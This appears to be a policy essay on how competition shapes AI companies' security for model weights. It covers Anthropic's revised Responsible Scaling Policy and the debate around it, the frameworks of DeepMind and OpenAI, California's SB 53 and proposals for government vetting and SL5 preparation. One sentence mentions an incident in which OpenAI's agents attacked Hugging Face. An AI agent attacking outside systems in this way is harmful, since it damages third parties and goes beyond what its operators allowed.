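Competition can also push companies to behave better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice it is known for. Amodei asks these recruits to mention the practice to the companies they turned down, and says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

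Competition for staff and customers may improve weight security less than it improves other practices. Outsiders can't easily see how well a company guards its weights, and the people it wants to recruit would have to put up with the controls. A researcher might admire a company for publishing its safety tests but turn down a job at one that searches its staff at the door. Business customers care about security, but mainly the security of their own data.

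Companies have copied one another's policies. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and GovAI counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. But a company can copy the form of a policy without promising the same level of protection.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company reducing its commitments because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if its security wasn't ready in time. More capable models were to meet a standard called ASL-4, which the company never fully defined. GovAI equates ASL-4's security requirements with RAND's SL4, which is aimed at state-sponsored attackers.

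Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Security near SL4 moved into the second group and remains there in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on a web page updated on 2 December.

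| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the place of the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers | Ambitious security research projects, and AI analysis of central records of its development work | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

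Anthropic gave up a promise about future models, for which it had not yet built the protection. It didn't remove any existing protection.

Anthropic explained the change as a collective action problem, in which a group benefits only if every member acts, but any member who acts alone loses out. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

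When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave more detail about what had gone wrong. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of ability, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in regulation.

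Anthropic said it had been able to introduce ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's statement that SL5 is not currently possible as an example. That statement is a good reason to doubt a promise of SL5, but a weaker reason to drop SL4, which RAND expected to be costly but didn't describe as unachievable. Anthropic could also have technically kept its promise by defining the higher standards loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

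### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, argues for it at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy gave little detail about its higher standards, but Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protection from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection so soon without either pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for example by making models available only in very limited settings.

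A comment beneath the post explains that selling a model makes this so difficult because Anthropic has to keep its weights in many internet-connected data centres to serve its customers. The commenter guessed that a company that moved its weights somewhere properly isolated would have to close its consumer product and lose 99% of its income. That figure isn't based on published accounts, but the commenter is right about the number of connected copies.

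Karnofsky concluded that a pause still wouldn't be worthwhile, at least for Anthropic acting alone in the conditions of early 2026. He argued that some companies close behind would try to overtake it. Governments wouldn't take the pause as a warning, because the evidence of danger was still too ambiguous to convince people who weren't already worried. Anthropic would look deluded, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Karnofsky also argued that a company in the lead can more credibly call for everyone to slow down than one that has already dropped out, just as a chess player who is winning can more credibly offer a draw.

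This argument differs from Anthropic's official one, which treats the race to powerful AI as a collective action problem. In such a problem, all the companies would prefer a general slowdown to a race, so they need only a way to trust one another. Karnofsky doesn't think the race is like this. The disagreement is about whether a rival would slow down if everybody else agreed to do so. Showing that the rival sees someone else's pause as an opportunity doesn't settle this, because that is true in any collective action problem. If the rival would slow down, a voluntary agreement with good monitoring might work, but if it wouldn't, somebody has to force it to.

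Karnofsky also thought the old policy was already harming Anthropic's work. If the company had decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, so it was under enormous pressure to decide that the model hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't believe this led the company to make any unreasonable judgements, but felt the pressure personally.

The security goals were too far off to guide anyone's work. Staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline wouldn't arrive soon. Karnofsky compares this with running a five-kilometre race, where aiming for a personal best produces a faster time than aiming for the world record. On this view, a company should look for the measures that reduce risk the most relative to the harm they do to its business. Burdensome rules that achieve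 little encourage staff to follow the letter of the rule and resent safety work in general.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have had to press the American government to act. All the commitments were therefore conditional, in principle, on what competitors did.

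Critics reply that Anthropic's staff didn't describe them that way. A commenter beneath Karnofsky's post reports more than a dozen conversations in which employees said that the policy bound the company. Some also said that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't achieve it. The commenter, an amateur in computer security, said at the time that this was absurd. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

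The same commenter describes a harm beyond Anthropic. People who wanted the United States to develop powerful AI before China would dismiss the objection that China could steal the weights, because Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If the commitment was never realistic, some of them may have chosen their strategy, or even their career, on a false assumption. This is one person's recollection, but a company that promises security nobody knows how to deliver does risk misleading people in this way.

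Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets that Anthropic's commitments are no longer binding. Even a promise that a company can revise discourages it from doing the wrong thing, and Anthropic says this had been good for safety. Without that effect, Mowshowitz argues, there are "no commitments, only statements of intent", and outsiders can only decide whether to trust the company's leaders. Mowshowitz still thinks it is better to end the experiment with binding commitments openly than to pretend it is working, and says a company whose commitment depends on its rivals should say so clearly.

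GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. Their main worry was that a company can now report that the risk is unacceptably high and release the model anyway, with less attention than it would attract by breaking a promise to pause. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They thought the realistic alternatives were to fall behind, or to keep the promise and then invoke the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to play down the risk. They preferred that the company state its limits honestly.

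Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its rivals. For example, it could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its security goals. A promise like that is much easier to keep than a promise to be safe from foreign states, and outsiders can check it.

The dispute partly depends on why the old policy worked. Karnofsky thinks it influenced the company mostly because everyone there knew that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. If so, a published list of goals should work nearly as well as a threat to stop training. The early record of the new goals is mixed. Anthropic had started the ambitious security research projects it had planned by April 2026, but in May it postponed the start of its isolated research environment (Anthropic 2026).

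### A company that slowed down anyway

In the same post, Karnofsky predicted that no leading AI company would significantly slow its development on its own because of a policy like this one. Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down, though no rule required it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company would have to wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build its successor.

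If the six-week delay held up all of the company's progress, it would slow the company by nearly 12% over a year. In the example of the four-month lead, that is just within what a company could accept to cut the risk of theft from 50% to 10%. The true loss is probably smaller, because researchers can do other work in the meantime. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, which doesn't suggest that investors expected it to fall disastrously behind, although a share price can move for many reasons in one day.

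The delay weakens the idea that competition leaves a company no room, because a leading developer judged that it could accept losing several weeks, which would be enough for some useful security work. But it doesn't refute Karnofsky. Six weeks is far shorter than the years that security against states might take, and Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Amodei's main reasons were also broader than theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was worried about how quickly AI was improving itself and about the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

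### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other developers had promised less in the first place. In 2025 Nevo compared Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's security plans for models that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Google DeepMind planned for SL2, which isn't designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. By Nevo's reading, OpenAI didn't commit to any specific security measure, benchmark or process for a comparable danger.

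In its framework, Google DeepMind acknowledges that stronger security can slow innovation and make useful capabilities less widely available, so it tries to match the level of security to the danger. It recommended higher levels than SL2 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Like Anthropic's new policy, the 2025 framework held that the value of one company's security depends on what the rest of the field does. If a rival with an equally capable model leaves its weights unprotected, a thief can steal from the rival instead.

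OpenAI made a similar reservation in its 2025 framework, which allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. All three companies have therefore linked their protection to that of their competitors. Each may be acting reasonably, but if they all wait for one another, none of them will adopt stronger protection.

A company with a vague commitment can still have strong security. Google has decades of experience defending its systems, and gave its employees security keys long before it published any policy on AI. OpenAI severely restricted access to its projects in 2025 without having promised to. But if either company later finds its controls inconvenient, its policy gives outsiders little to hold it to.

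### Rules for everyone

The obvious remedy is to make every developer adopt the same measures. In the lead-time example, a company acting alone could accept a slowdown of no more than 15%, but a common rule made a 20% slowdown worthwhile.

Anthropic's policy notes another advantage of common safety rules. Companies need strict security partly because a careless rival might steal a model and use it without safeguards. If the rival has to follow the same safety rules, its theft of a model is less dangerous, so companies covered by credible rules needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. They would still have to defend against everyone else. Common rules could therefore reduce both the security each company needs and the competitive disadvantage of adopting it. This helps little if the most capable thieves are foreign states, unless those states also join.

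Amodei wants leading developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, but warns that some kinds of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is presumably the main obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

The American government has so far preferred voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that in September six AI companies agreed with the White House on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an agreement might reassure companies that their rivals are making some effort,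 but it doesn't stop a company from dropping an expensive control when competition gets tighter.

In the November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would bind all leading developers and cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how quickly AI may be used to improve AI, and the overall pace of progress. None of these five areas is about protecting weights, but a general limit on speed would make strong security less of a competitive disadvantage. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build the next one. If every company had to wait that long, a security team could spend two months moving the model into a better-protected system without the company falling behind its competitors.

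### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require companies to publish their plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, whether by outsiders or by its own staff. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company would comply whether it described and provided SL2 security or SL4.

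The penalties are also small compared with the cost of strong security. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, whereas a 5% loss of research output would cost the company in the earlier example $500 million a year. Because the law requires a company to follow its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise as little as possible. Anthropic uses a separate document to meet its legal duties, so the goals in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* don't automatically become legal obligations.

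SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A company could lose its best model to a foreign state and have no duty under this provision to tell anyone, so rivals and regulators wouldn't learn from the theft.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires published safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further on security. Companies that sign it must state which attackers, including insiders, their protections are meant to stop, and choose measures to match. Signing is voluntary, but it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

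Requiring a published plan is easier than requiring a particular level of security, partly because nobody has shown that a leading AI company can work at SL4 or SL5. Karnofsky has the impression from policy discussions that officials care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down, and that they are much more willing to require something companies already do than something nobody has tried.

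### Government help with vetting and intelligence

Governments could also take over some of the work, such as vetting staff. A company can check a job applicant's references, but it can't see intelligence files that might reveal ties to a foreign spy agency. Thiergart and colleagues think their five clearance levels are the closest a private company can get to government vetting, and they leave open whether that is enough for SL5. Government vetting might require a classified contract or a new law.

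Nevo suggests that American security agencies develop a screening process for AI staff that doesn't delay recruitment too much. The nuclear industry is a precedent, as its regulator already has special rules for screening workers. Nevo also wants intelligence agencies to warn companies about specific threats, and to speed up security clearances so that more company staff can read those warnings. Companies could then concentrate on the attacks that states are planning, and perhaps drop some controls that only guard against attacks that no state is planning.

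Nevo's plan would have government hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, using the same methods as foreign states, including undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and real staff passwords. This would give companies evidence they can't get from commercial testers about whether their most disruptive controls work.

The most expensive proposal is a data centre built to SL5. It would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own it and run it in partnership with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories. Nevo would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do large-scale training. Because public money would pay for the building, a company that used it would lose less ground to its rivals. But the company's researchers would still work under the restrictions, and some companies would hesitate to keep their most valuable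 property in a government building.

### Preparing early

The SL5 Task Force, for which Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard, proposes to postpone much of the loss in productivity. It wants companies to prepare for SL5 without adopting it yet, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could adopt it within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings, specialised hardware and a trained security organisation. Nevo argues that the country as a whole should prepare in the same way, and that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them yet.

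In the lead-time example, a company that works 20% slower for a whole year loses 2.4 months of progress. If it prepares in advance and works under the strict rules only for the last three months, it loses 0.6 months. It still has to pay for buildings that may stand unused, but that helps rivals much less than a year of slower research would.

The company's weights are less well protected in the meantime. That may be acceptable if, as the Task Force expects, early models are much less dangerous than later ones. The Task Force mainly intends this approach for a company close to fully automating AI research. At that point, Thiergart and colleagues argue, a model's value comes more from the research it does inside the company and less from sales to customers. Cutting the model off from the internet would then cost the company less income, though the restrictions would affect the research that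 had become the model's main source of value.

The hardest part is deciding when to start strengthening security. Protection can take six months to put in place, and a company may be only four months ahead of its competitors, so it has to decide before it has the model it wants to protect. Anthropic's experience suggests that the evidence will probably still be ambiguous then. Waiting for proof will delay the protection too long, but acting on the first warning may make the company work more slowly than necessary for a year.

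A company also cannot prepare everything it needs in advance. Researchers who have never worked in an isolated network would be slow at first, and staff who joined an open company might refuse the vetting or leave. Regular practice would reveal some of these problems. For instance, a company could move one team into the secure area for a month each year and record how much less the team got done.
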